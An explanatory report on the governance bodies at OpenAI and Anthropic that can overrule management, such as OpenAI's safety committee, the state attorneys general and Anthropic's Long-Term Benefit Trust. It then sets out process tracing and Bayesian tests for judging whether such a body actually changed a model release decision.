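# Tracing whether governance bodies changed decisions at AI developers

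## The bodies that can overrule an AI developer's management

An AI developer's chief executive and staff decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. At a few of the leading developers, bodies outside management also hold legal power over those choices. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a committee with authority to halt a release, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the charity that controls the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects most of its directors.

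A body can hold the power to overrule management for years without using it. A late release is weak evidence that a body used its power, since management may have chosen the delay or the model may not have been ready. Asking the people involved does not always help either. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's committee, declined to say in a 2025 Associated Press interview whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

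In this report, a governance body is a board, trust, board committee or public authority with power over a company's management. The term excludes panels of outside experts that can only give advice, which are advisory councils.

### Public benefit corporations

In an ordinary corporation, a board of directors picks the chief executive and oversees the company's work. Anthropic pointed out in a 2023 explanation of its own governance that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push a board toward the stockholders' financial interests.

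OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose, written into the company's charter, alongside stockholders' financial returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business has the same mission as its parent charity, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone.

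This duty is loose because nobody sets how much weight directors must give each interest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the legal form as allowing directors to pursue profit and public benefit together. Anthropic acknowledged in its own explanation that the form gives directors legal room to consider the public's interests when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a system, but does not make them answerable to the public. A board that carefully considers a risky launch and then approves it has probably met its legal duty. The legal form by itself therefore puts no one above management except an ordinary board. OpenAI and Anthropic each have additional governance structures, which differ considerably.

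### OpenAI's two boards and the safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both. The Foundation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to the mission and to the public it should benefit. Under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission or sells its material assets.

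The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is the part of the structure most closely involved in individual releases. OpenAI named four members in 2024: Kolter, the Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Christiano was also one of the first members of Anthropic's trust. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major models. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

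The business, OpenAI Group PBC, has its own board, which oversees the company's executives and answers to the Foundation. A majority of its directors must be neither employees nor managers. Under a condition OpenAI accepted in 2025, the directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, when the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027.

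This structure has a charity overseeing a company, but many of the same people sit on both boards. Kolter and Christiano do not; they may observe meetings of the business's board but cannot vote there. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Many directors would also be overruling themselves if the Foundation's board overruled the business's board. The committee is more likely to reach a separate judgment because its chair cannot sit on the business's board, so it is the natural place to look for an intervention over a release.

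None of these bodies makes the ordinary release decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can step into that process, but otherwise the decision is left to management.

### How attorneys general come to supervise a charity

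The attorneys general of Delaware and California are their states' elected chief legal officers. Their role here comes from an old feature of charity law, and neither has any general authority over AI companies' boards.

A company's owners will usually notice if directors squander its assets, and can sue if they do, but a charity has no owners. Its donors have given their money away, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to bring a case, so the law makes the state responsible for acting on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

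Delaware has this role because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit there, and California has a claim because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in the state. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making sure that charities keep to their founding documents, and protecting their assets. It covers "foreign" (out-of-state) nonprofits if they do business or hold assets in California. It also covers "public benefit corporations", which in California law are a kind of nonprofit, not the for-profit Delaware form that Anthropic and OpenAI's business use.

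The OpenAI nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of, and stake in, a very large business, so a plan to reorganise that business would also change what a charity owned. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, reviewed the same transaction. Both had leverage because they could object, and in October 2025 both agreed not to, on conditions.

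These powers concern OpenAI's structure, and the California memorandum gives the attorney general no vote on whether the company releases a model. The office can meet with the company's leaders several times a year, must receive notice before the Foundation materially changes the safety committee's authority, and can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. To affect a single release, an attorney general would have to use those channels, which would probably leave a record in letters or court papers.

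No charity controls Anthropic. Its trust holds stock with no economic value and has a different legal status from a charity, so the grounds on which two attorneys general became involved in OpenAI's affairs do not obviously apply to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's board, its risk committee and the Trust

Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has elected four of the company's seven directors and stockholders have elected the other three. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes in the stockholder elections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

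Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. The Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* named the committee's members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it sits inside the company's own board, and no public document like the California memorandum spells out a right for it to halt a release.

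The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five seats whose members, the trustees, hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the four members of October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security
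- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and sitting trustees elect new ones.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It also advises the company's leaders on major decisions and receives notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions, and that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Evidence of the Trust's influence is therefore probably easier to find in the choice or removal of a director than in a blocked routine product launch.

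The one exception is in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgment on whether the assessment, and the plan to develop or deploy that rests on it, is adequate. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' systems already pose the same risks, so that its own adds relatively little, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the Trust something close to a veto over such decisions. Sharma, who serves on international AI standards bodies, still asked who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds, and what happens if management, the board and the Trust disagree.

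Outside that case, it is harder to tell who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the company's prospectus did not seem to explicitly require it to defer to the board on such questions.

### Holding a power and using it

Every power above is formal authority, meaning it is written into a charter, an agreement or a policy, whether or not anyone has used it. Exercised authority is what a body has done with that power. In a November 2026 article marking Anthropic's listing and three years since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Stokel-Walker also distinguished a legal right to intervene from actual intervention.

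Even formal control can be less solid than a charter suggests. When Narasimhan joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. By early October, one of their four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post on the company's pre-listing charter, counted three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The Trust still had the right to elect a majority, but for the time being its appointees did not make up one.

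Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but the California memorandum, from the same autumn, uses the word "require". Kolter may only have been speaking loosely, but the difference matters because management can refuse a request and cannot lawfully refuse an order. Nobody outside can tell which word describes what the committee does without seeing it handle a real case. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, thought the 2025 commitments could turn out to be a very big deal or "just be the words on paper", and said it was too early to know which.

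A body might leave a real power unused for ordinary commercial reasons. Sharma imagines a launch with customers waiting and computing capacity already reserved. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Whoever has the right to insist on a delay must be willing to cost the company that money. Sharma advises boards to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch and find out whether the company could afford it. If it could not, the written authority to require a delay is much weaker than it appears.

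A governance body's decision can be reversed even when the body had the power to make it. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. He returned within four days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

A focus on whether governance bodies use their powers can miss some of their influence, because a veto can change decisions without being cast. If managers expect the committee to say no, they may add safeguards before they ask, and the committee will have changed the decision without any recorded act. Under Anthropic's 2023 account of the Trust, directors who owe their seats to the trustees will similarly have reason to weigh the public's interests properly, so the trustees should rarely need to act. That could well be true, but a body with no influence would leave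 the same record. The word "intervention" is therefore best kept for an act by a governance body that makes a decision differ from what management would otherwise have done. Claims of influence through anticipation also need evidence, such as a planning document in which managers cite the objection they expect.

### Why follow a single decision

Comparing companies could show whether those with strong oversight bodies behave more cautiously, and scholars have begun this work. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* examines the unusual arrangements at AI startups and discusses the idea of a mandatory board committee on safety and security. Fortune (2026) covered a paper on "guardians", people whom a company appoints to protect its mission, that harshly criticized OpenAI's 2023 board. The paper argued that the directors hurt investors and set back the safety they meant to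 defend, because Altman stayed while they and several safety-minded researchers left. That may be right, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved had the board done nothing, and an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.

Comparing companies is difficult because there are so few of them and they differ in so many ways at once. OpenAI has a controlling charity, a committee with an express power to halt releases, and oversight from two attorneys general. Anthropic has a trust, founders with just over half of the general vote, and public stockholders. The two also differ in age, products, leaders and finances. If one held back more models than the other, any of these differences could explain it equally well. Even the simplest statistical model needs at least eleven companies to separate the effects of ten features, and far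 more to give a reliable answer. Causation may also run the other way, since founders who already worry about safety are the ones likely to set up a safety trust. A single decision, by contrast, can supply many observations, such as the plan before the body heard about the matter, the date of its briefing, any objection it made, the revised plan, and somebody's stated reason for the revision. Each can fit or contradict the claim that the body made the difference.

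Suppose a developer schedules a model for March and releases it in May with tighter limits on what users can do. An outsider can't tell whether a committee demanded the limits or management wanted them all along, but the order of events inside the company can show which is more likely. If the March plan lacked the limits, the committee asked for them in writing in February, and the engineers began work on them the week after, there is good evidence that the committee caused the change. If the engineers had already started in January, that evidence is weak. Social scientists call this method process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the traces that each step of the cause would leave.

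Good evidence that a committee intervened at OpenAI in one month would not establish that such committees usually work, or that this one will act next time. Tracing interventions also requires records, which companies have little obligation to publish. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed". On joining the safety committee, Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That is a sensible standard for deciding whether a company is safe, but it does not show who made it safe, because a delayed release looks the same to outsiders whether the committee or the chief executive ordered it.

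## Stating a claim that a body changed a decision

The claim that a board "acts as a check" on management is too vague for a document to contradict. It is consistent with a model coming out on schedule, since the board could have reviewed the model and been satisfied, and with a delay, since the board could have reviewed it and been dissatisfied.

The political scientist Robert Dahl pointed out in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that it is not very useful to say that the US president has power over Congress. A useful statement would also include where the power comes from, how the president uses it, which actions of Congress it affects and how strongly. Likewise, an AI developer's safety committee might draw its power from a clause that lets it halt releases, use that power by sending management a written demand, and affect the date of one launch.

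A testable claim specifies the body, the decision, the date the body acted, what management planned beforehand, and what changed. "The board keeps launches safe" is not testable because it specifies only the body.

The date matters because a cause has to come before its effect, but the apparent order can mislead. Dahl describes a company whose president seems to run it, since the top officials comply at once with every policy he announces. It turns out that the head of sales suggested each policy to him first. A safety committee could similarly vote to "require" a new safeguard that managers had already written into its briefing papers. Management would then have made the decision, even though the committee's vote was genuine.

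Management's earlier plan is usually the hardest of the five to find, and the claim depends on it most. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p2 is the probability when A does not. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves that chance unchanged, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. Nobody can measure p2 for a single release, because the release happens only once, with the committee in place. The best substitute is the launch plan just before the committee acted.

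A company's past practice is a poor substitute for knowing what managers would have done without the committee. If managers plan to drop a safeguard that earlier models had and the committee refuses, the safeguard stays and outsiders see no change, even though the committee changed the decision. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, makes a similar point about lobbyists, who may fail to get what they want and still prevent something worse.

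### The five links

Researchers who trace a lobby group's influence, according to Dür, look at what the group wanted, what it did to get it, whether it could reach the decision-makers, how they responded and how closely the result matched. A claim about a governance body breaks down in much the same way into five links, and it needs all of them:

1. The body was informed.
2. It took a position.
3. The position differed from management's plan.
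4. The decision changed because of it.
5. The change lasted.

A board that hears of a decision afterwards cannot have changed it, so proof that it was informed needs a date. Agendas, slides, attendance lists and the email that delivered a test report can all supply one. The best evidence on how boards receive information comes from *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), which uses a year of uncensored board minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held large stakes. At one company, the chief executive had to replace a major strategic partner. He regularly updated the board on his negotiations, but he chose the new partner himself and announced the choice as another update. The board was first asked to decide something two meetings later, when it approved the legal papers.

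A position is a definite view about what the company should do. A vote, a resolution, a letter to the chief executive or minutes recording an objection would show one. Even sharp questions are weaker evidence. Directors in the Israeli study asked for more information or an update on 8% of the matters before them, which shows attention but not what they wanted.

To establish that the body's position differed from management's plan, a researcher has to compare the body's demand with a launch plan that predates it. A release calendar, a draft announcement or a contract that promises customers a launch date can substitute for the plan. If the plan already contained the safeguard the body asked for, the claim fails, however firm the body's letter was.

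Showing that the body caused the change is harder. A dated, revised plan shows that something changed after the demand. Evidence of the reason has to come from elsewhere, ideally from a message written at the time in which a manager tells staff why the plan changed. Two of the Israeli boards thought that their chief executive's budget needed substantial cuts. One refused to approve the budget and demanded a new one. The other approved the budget unchanged after the chief executive said he regarded its interference as close to a vote of no confidence. Both boards were informed and disagreed with management, but only the first changed a decision.

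A year is a reasonable interval after which to check whether a change lasted, since the company may have dropped a safeguard without telling anyone. For a delay, it is useful to check whether the company used the extra time for what the body wanted and did the same for its next model. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman did not last, as it was reversed within four days.

Researchers will often find no record for one of the links. Dür warns that they may then conclude that nothing happened when they only lack sources, especially if the talks took place behind closed doors. A researcher should therefore distinguish between having no record of an objection and having minutes that record approval without objection, because only the minutes count against the claim.

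### Lesser kinds of influence

Most dealings between a governance body and management stop short of a veto. The table sets the common kinds against the links.

| What the body did | Links this supplies | What the claim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Received a briefing | Informed | An objection, and a change that followed from it |
| Gave its views when management consulted it | Informed; a position, if the views were definite | A difference from the plan, and evidence that management acted on it |
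| Approved what management had already decided | Informed; a position | Nothing can complete it, because the position matched the plan |
| Attached conditions to its approval | Informed; a position; a difference, if the plan lacked the conditions | Evidence that managers would not have met the conditions anyway, and that they kept to them |
| Delayed a release | Informed; a position; a difference | Evidence that the release was otherwise ready, and that the company used the time |
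| Vetoed a release | Informed; a position; a difference | Evidence that the product stayed back, including under another name |
| Replaced managers | Informed; a position on who should manage | Evidence that the successors decided differently and that the old managers did not return |

Vetoes are rare in ordinary companies. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards voted outright against management in 0.9% of decisions, and wholly or partly against it in 2.5%. Management offered a board more than one option in only 1% of decisions. But boards took some initiative on 8.1% of the matters they discussed, ranging from small revisions to a lease to a whole new policy. If AI developers' boards behave similarly, it is better to look for interventions in conditions and amendments than in refusals. The comparison is loose, since government ministers appointed these directors and the companies paid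 them a small fixed fee per meeting. Still, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think the pattern matches what interviews with directors of large listed companies have found.

The public may also not notice when a board forces out its chief executive, the strongest act a board can take. During the year of the study, four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced a departure that could have looked voluntary. At one company, directors told the chief executive several times that they no longer thought he was the right person. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company issued a standard announcement thanking him for his contribution.

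A claim that a body changed a decision should also state how much changed, which is a separate question. Dür discusses a study of an oil companies' forum that had successfully opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had influenced only technical questions, but Dür thought that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. A committee that adds one test to one launch has intervened, even if the launch otherwise goes ahead as planned.

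### Influence by anticipation

When managers plan around an objection they expect, political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Dür's example is the European Union's farm policy, where the Commission probably shapes its reform proposals around what farm lobbies would say. The lobbies may then have a large effect even if they do very little.

The five links do not fit this case as they stand. The committee may never see the original plan, so it cannot object to it, and the only plan it receives is one it likes. The managers, however, believe that the committee would find out about the original plan, object and insist. A testable claim has to be about that belief, stating that on a given date these managers expected this body to refuse and changed the plan for that reason.

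Very few documents could support a claim that a body changed a decision. The most useful would be two drafts of a launch plan where only the later one includes a safeguard, with a margin comment such as "the committee won't accept this without outside testing". Testimony from the person who made the change would also help, though people remember their motives imperfectly. The committee's history matters too, because managers have more reason to plan around a committee that recently blocked a launch than one that has never refused anything.

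Lobbying researchers face the same shortage of evidence. According to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), little is known about how far interest groups achieve their goals without actively lobbying.

### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is another cause that could have produced the same decision. Six of them come up so often that a researcher should check each one every time, and each would leave its own kind of record:

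- Management would have done it anyway. Drafts or emails from before the body acted would already contain the change.
- A technical or capacity problem caused the delay. Engineers would have reported failed tests, or a supplier would have delivered chips late.
- The government pressed for it. There would be letters, orders or meetings with officials.
- Litigation forced it. The change would match the terms of a settlement or the timing of a hearing.
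- Staff or investors revolted. There would be open letters, threats to resign or conditions on funding.
- Publicity embarrassed the company. Critical coverage would come shortly before the change, and managers would mention it to each other.

A model can be delayed for several of these reasons in turn. OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, before the end of June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that Altman then put it off until later in the summer because researchers had made unexpected progress. In July, when the model was due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety testing (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that it was released on 5 August. Neither of Altman's explanations mentioned a governance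 body. A committee might demand more safety testing, but a cautious chief executive might also order it.

Government pressure can be easier to document. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the company complied but objected to the process. In early July, Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that a full release was days away. The public record contains the request, management's disagreement, the changed plan and an end date for the limits. No comparable public record exists for any release that OpenAI's safety committee may have altered.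 Sometimes the government gives an order instead of making a request. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models earlier that June.

Two causes can also operate together when either would have produced the effect alone. In *Causation As Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis discusses such cases, in which the effect depends on neither cause. If a committee demands a six-week delay and the chips are six weeks late, the release would have slipped without the committee. The demand was enough to cause the delay, since the committee would have got its way had the chips arrived on time, but it made no difference to the delay and so does not count as an intervention.

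### A release that slips by six weeks

Suppose a developer planned to release a model on 14 April but released it on 26 May, and its safety committee met after the decision to launch but before the launch. A careful observer says that on 17 March the committee required outside testing of whether the model could help with cyberattacks, that management had planned to release on 14 April without such testing, and that the requirement delayed the release by six weeks. A less careful observer who admires the company says only that the committee acted as a check.

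The company's files contain these records:

- 2 March: a launch plan with a release date of 14 April and no outside testing
- 12 March: a memo from the head of infrastructure, warning that the chips needed to run the model for customers will not arrive until 22 May
- 17 March: slides on the model's hacking ability, and minutes in which the committee requires outside testing before release
- 20 March: a revised plan with outside testing from 30 March to 24 April and release on 26 May, and a note that the testing is "at the committee's direction"
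- the following spring: the first launch plan for the next model, which includes outside testing

The admirer's claim is consistent with every item in the file. It would also be consistent with a file showing that the committee approved the model without comment and the company released it on time, so the file is not evidence for the claim.

The records at first support the careful observer's claim. The slides show that the committee was informed, and the minutes record its position. The plan of 2 March shows that this position differed from management's, and the revised plan came three days after the meeting. Someone with only these records would probably report that the committee had held back the model for six weeks.

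The memo of 12 March refutes that part of the claim. The company could not have released the model before 22 May whatever the committee did, and the outside testers finished four weeks before that date. The plan of 2 March was already out of date when the committee met, so it was the wrong plan to compare with the outcome.

Management had not planned the testing, the committee required it, the note gives the committee's direction as the reason, and the company kept the testing for the next model. This evidence supports the claim that the committee added a test to this release and the next one, but had no effect on the date.

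Even this smaller claim could be wrong, because managers might have decided on outside testing themselves once they learned on 12 March that they had five spare weeks. If an email from 14 March recorded that decision, it would show that management chose the test before the committee asked for it. The careful observer would then have to give up the claim entirely, although the admirer could still say that the committee acted as a check.

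## Testing the claim against the evidence

A document is evidence for a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if a rival explanation is true. The larger the gap, the stronger the evidence. Process tracing is largely a disciplined way of making this comparison.

The term "process tracing" comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers used it around 1970 for the study of the intermediate steps in people's thinking. According to *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2012), the political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for explaining historical events. George and Bennett later illustrated the method with a row of fifty dominoes that once stood upright and now lie flat. The first domino may have toppled the rest, or somebody may have bumped the table. An investigator would ask whether anyone heard the dominoes fall one after another, and would look at how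 each one lies. Similarly, to find out whether a safety committee's objection led to a changed release plan, a researcher has to examine the emails and redrafted schedules in between.

### Four tests

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, Van Evera sorts tests of a claim by whether its predictions are certain and whether they are unique. A prediction is certain if the evidence must turn up whenever the claim is true. It is unique if no other known explanation predicts the same evidence. Collier (2011) restates the scheme in *Understanding Process Tracing* by asking whether passing a test is necessary for accepting the claim, and whether it is sufficient.

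Passing a straw-in-the-wind test slightly supports a claim, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting it. Suppose a release slips by three weeks shortly after a safety committee meets. The delay is a little more likely if the committee forced a change, but releases often slip for other reasons, and a committee can change a launch without delaying it.

A true claim has to pass a hoop test, but false claims often pass it too. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. For a committee, the equivalent is whether it knew about the release before management made the final decision. If it did, the claim is still possible but only slightly better supported, because committees hear about many releases that they do not change.

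Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary to confirm a claim. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost certainly guilty, but many murderers are never seen with one. A dated minute that records management's plan and the committee's contrary demand comes close to this standard. The absence of such a minute would prove much less, since the committee could have changed the plan in a phone call. Bennett and Checkel point out that even a smoking gun may prove little if the murder took place at a crowded shooting range. Similarly, the words "the committee required" in a minute are weak evidence if the committee's secretary writes them above every list of safeguards, including those management proposed.

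In a doubly decisive test, passing is both necessary and sufficient to confirm a claim. For example, a bank's security camera that records the robbers' faces can show whether a suspect is guilty. A developer could create something similar by making its chief executive log the reason for every change to a launch plan and the name of whoever ordered it. An entry naming the committee would nearly prove the claim, while one naming a chip shortage would nearly rule it out. Van Evera notes that such tests are rare, but Collier shows that several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which Collier uses for teaching, hoop tests clear two of the three suspects in a horse trainer's death, and four minor clues then point to the horse, the third suspect.

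"Necessary" and "sufficient" are slightly too strong in practice, because calendars contain mistakes and people can backdate minutes. Bennett and Checkel advise researchers never to treat an explanation as 100% certain.

Mahoney, another political scientist, notes that these tests can help establish that one event happened, that a second followed it, and that the first caused the second.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

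Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts numbers on all this. It works most simply with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the researcher sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

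In this example, the claim that a safety committee made management change its plan for a release has a prior probability of 0.2. The probabilities assigned here are illustrative. The prior should be low because boards seldom oppose management, as the study of Israeli company minutes found. It should be higher than the study's 2.5%, because researchers usually look into a release only when something about it has visibly changed.

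The company then issues a press release saying that the committee "reviewed" the release. The company would very probably say this if the committee had forced a change (probability 0.9), and would probably say it even if the committee had changed nothing (0.8). The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.28. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 0.22, up from 0.20, so the press release is almost no evidence that the committee forced a change.

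The next piece of evidence is the dated minute, which records management's plan and the committee's contrary demand. Suppose the probability of such a minute is 0.3 if the claim is true, since minutes are often terse and rarely record both positions. If the claim is false, such a minute would exist only if the committee had made a firm demand that had no effect on the decision, so suppose the probability is only 0.01. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which raises the odds from 0.28 to about 8.4, a probability of about 0.89.

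The minute accounts for nearly all of this increase. Without the press release, it would have raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.88. The result is the same whichever item the researcher considers first, as *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains.

The same arithmetic shows how the four tests differ. Each row below starts from a probability of 0.2:

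| Test | Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New probability if the evidence exists | New probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The release slips soon after a committee meeting | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Hoop | The committee heard of the release before the decision | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.29 | under 0.01 |
| Smoking gun | A minute records the plan and a contrary demand | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
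| Doubly decisive | The release log names the committee | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The last column applies only to a researcher who has seen the files and knows that the evidence is not there.

Fairfield, a political scientist, and Charman, a physicist, prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so they can add the weights of successive pieces instead of multiplying the ratios. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people cannot reliably judge their own confidence more finely than one decibel. The press release weighs about half a decibel, so nobody could be expected to notice its effect. The minute weighs about 15 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating roughly 30 decibels as decisive, meaning the evidence is a thousand times more probable under one explanation than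 under another. By that standard, the minute is strong but not decisive evidence.

They also think researchers could do without the four named tests, because evidence varies by degree, not type. They cite a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the evidence has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. That amounts to only 6 decibels, which would raise the claim's probability from 0.2 to just 0.5. They are right about the mathematics, but the names still help a researcher decide what to look for. Hoop tests are an easy way to discard bad claims early, but a claim that survives them still needs something like a smoking gun.

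### Comparing the claim with named rivals

The figure of 0.01 above is a simplification, because a claim can be false in many ways, and the same evidence may be likely under one of them and very unlikely under another. Fairfield and Charman recommend working out the probability of the evidence under each rival explanation separately. They give the example of a murder suspect whose glove turns up at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

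For the release, suppose the claim about the committee has two rivals. Management may have decided on the change by itself (prior probability 0.6), or a late delivery of chips may have forced it (0.2). The claim about the committee still has a prior of 0.2. If managers had already chosen the change, their plan would include it and the committee would have had nothing to contradict, so the minute has a probability of only 0.005. Late chips could have left the written plan as it was, so a contrary demand is somewhat more likely, at 0.025. The average over the two rivals, weighted by their priors, is still 0.01.

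After the minute is taken into account, the probability that the committee caused the change is 0.88, as before. The probability that management made the change on its own has dropped from 0.6 to 0.04, and the probability that late chips caused it has dropped from 0.2 to 0.07. Late chips are now the more likely alternative, so the researcher should look for delivery records next. Suppose the researcher finds an email in which the supplier warns that the chips might be late. If the probability of such a warning is 0.9 when late chips caused the change and 0.1 otherwise, the committee's probability falls to 0.56 and that of late chips rises to 0.42. A researcher who had only compared "true" with "false" might not have looked for the email.

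Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president challenged it publicly during an election campaign about inequality. Rival explanations included that Chile's party system encourages consensus, and that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose because fewer of their assets still qualified for the subsidy. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms, but dropped the idea each time because the right would resist.

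Fairfield and Charman judged that this evidence favoured the president's challenge over the consensus explanation by 30 decibels. The party system had not changed, so it should have produced agreement in the earlier years too. They judged that the same interviews favoured the president's challenge over the explanation about shrinking assets by only 3 decibels. Similarly, if an AI developer's managers had refused a particular safeguard at three earlier launches, that history would count heavily against the idea that they had always wanted it, but would hardly count against the idea that it had recently become cheap.

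### Reports that share a source

Suppose a director tells a reporter that the board held back a model, and four news outlets carry the story. The first report is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the other three outlets only rewrote that story, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so their reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1. Together, the four reports raise a probability of 0.2 to 0.43. Treating them as independent, each with a ratio of 3, would give a combined ratio of 81 and a probability of 0.95.

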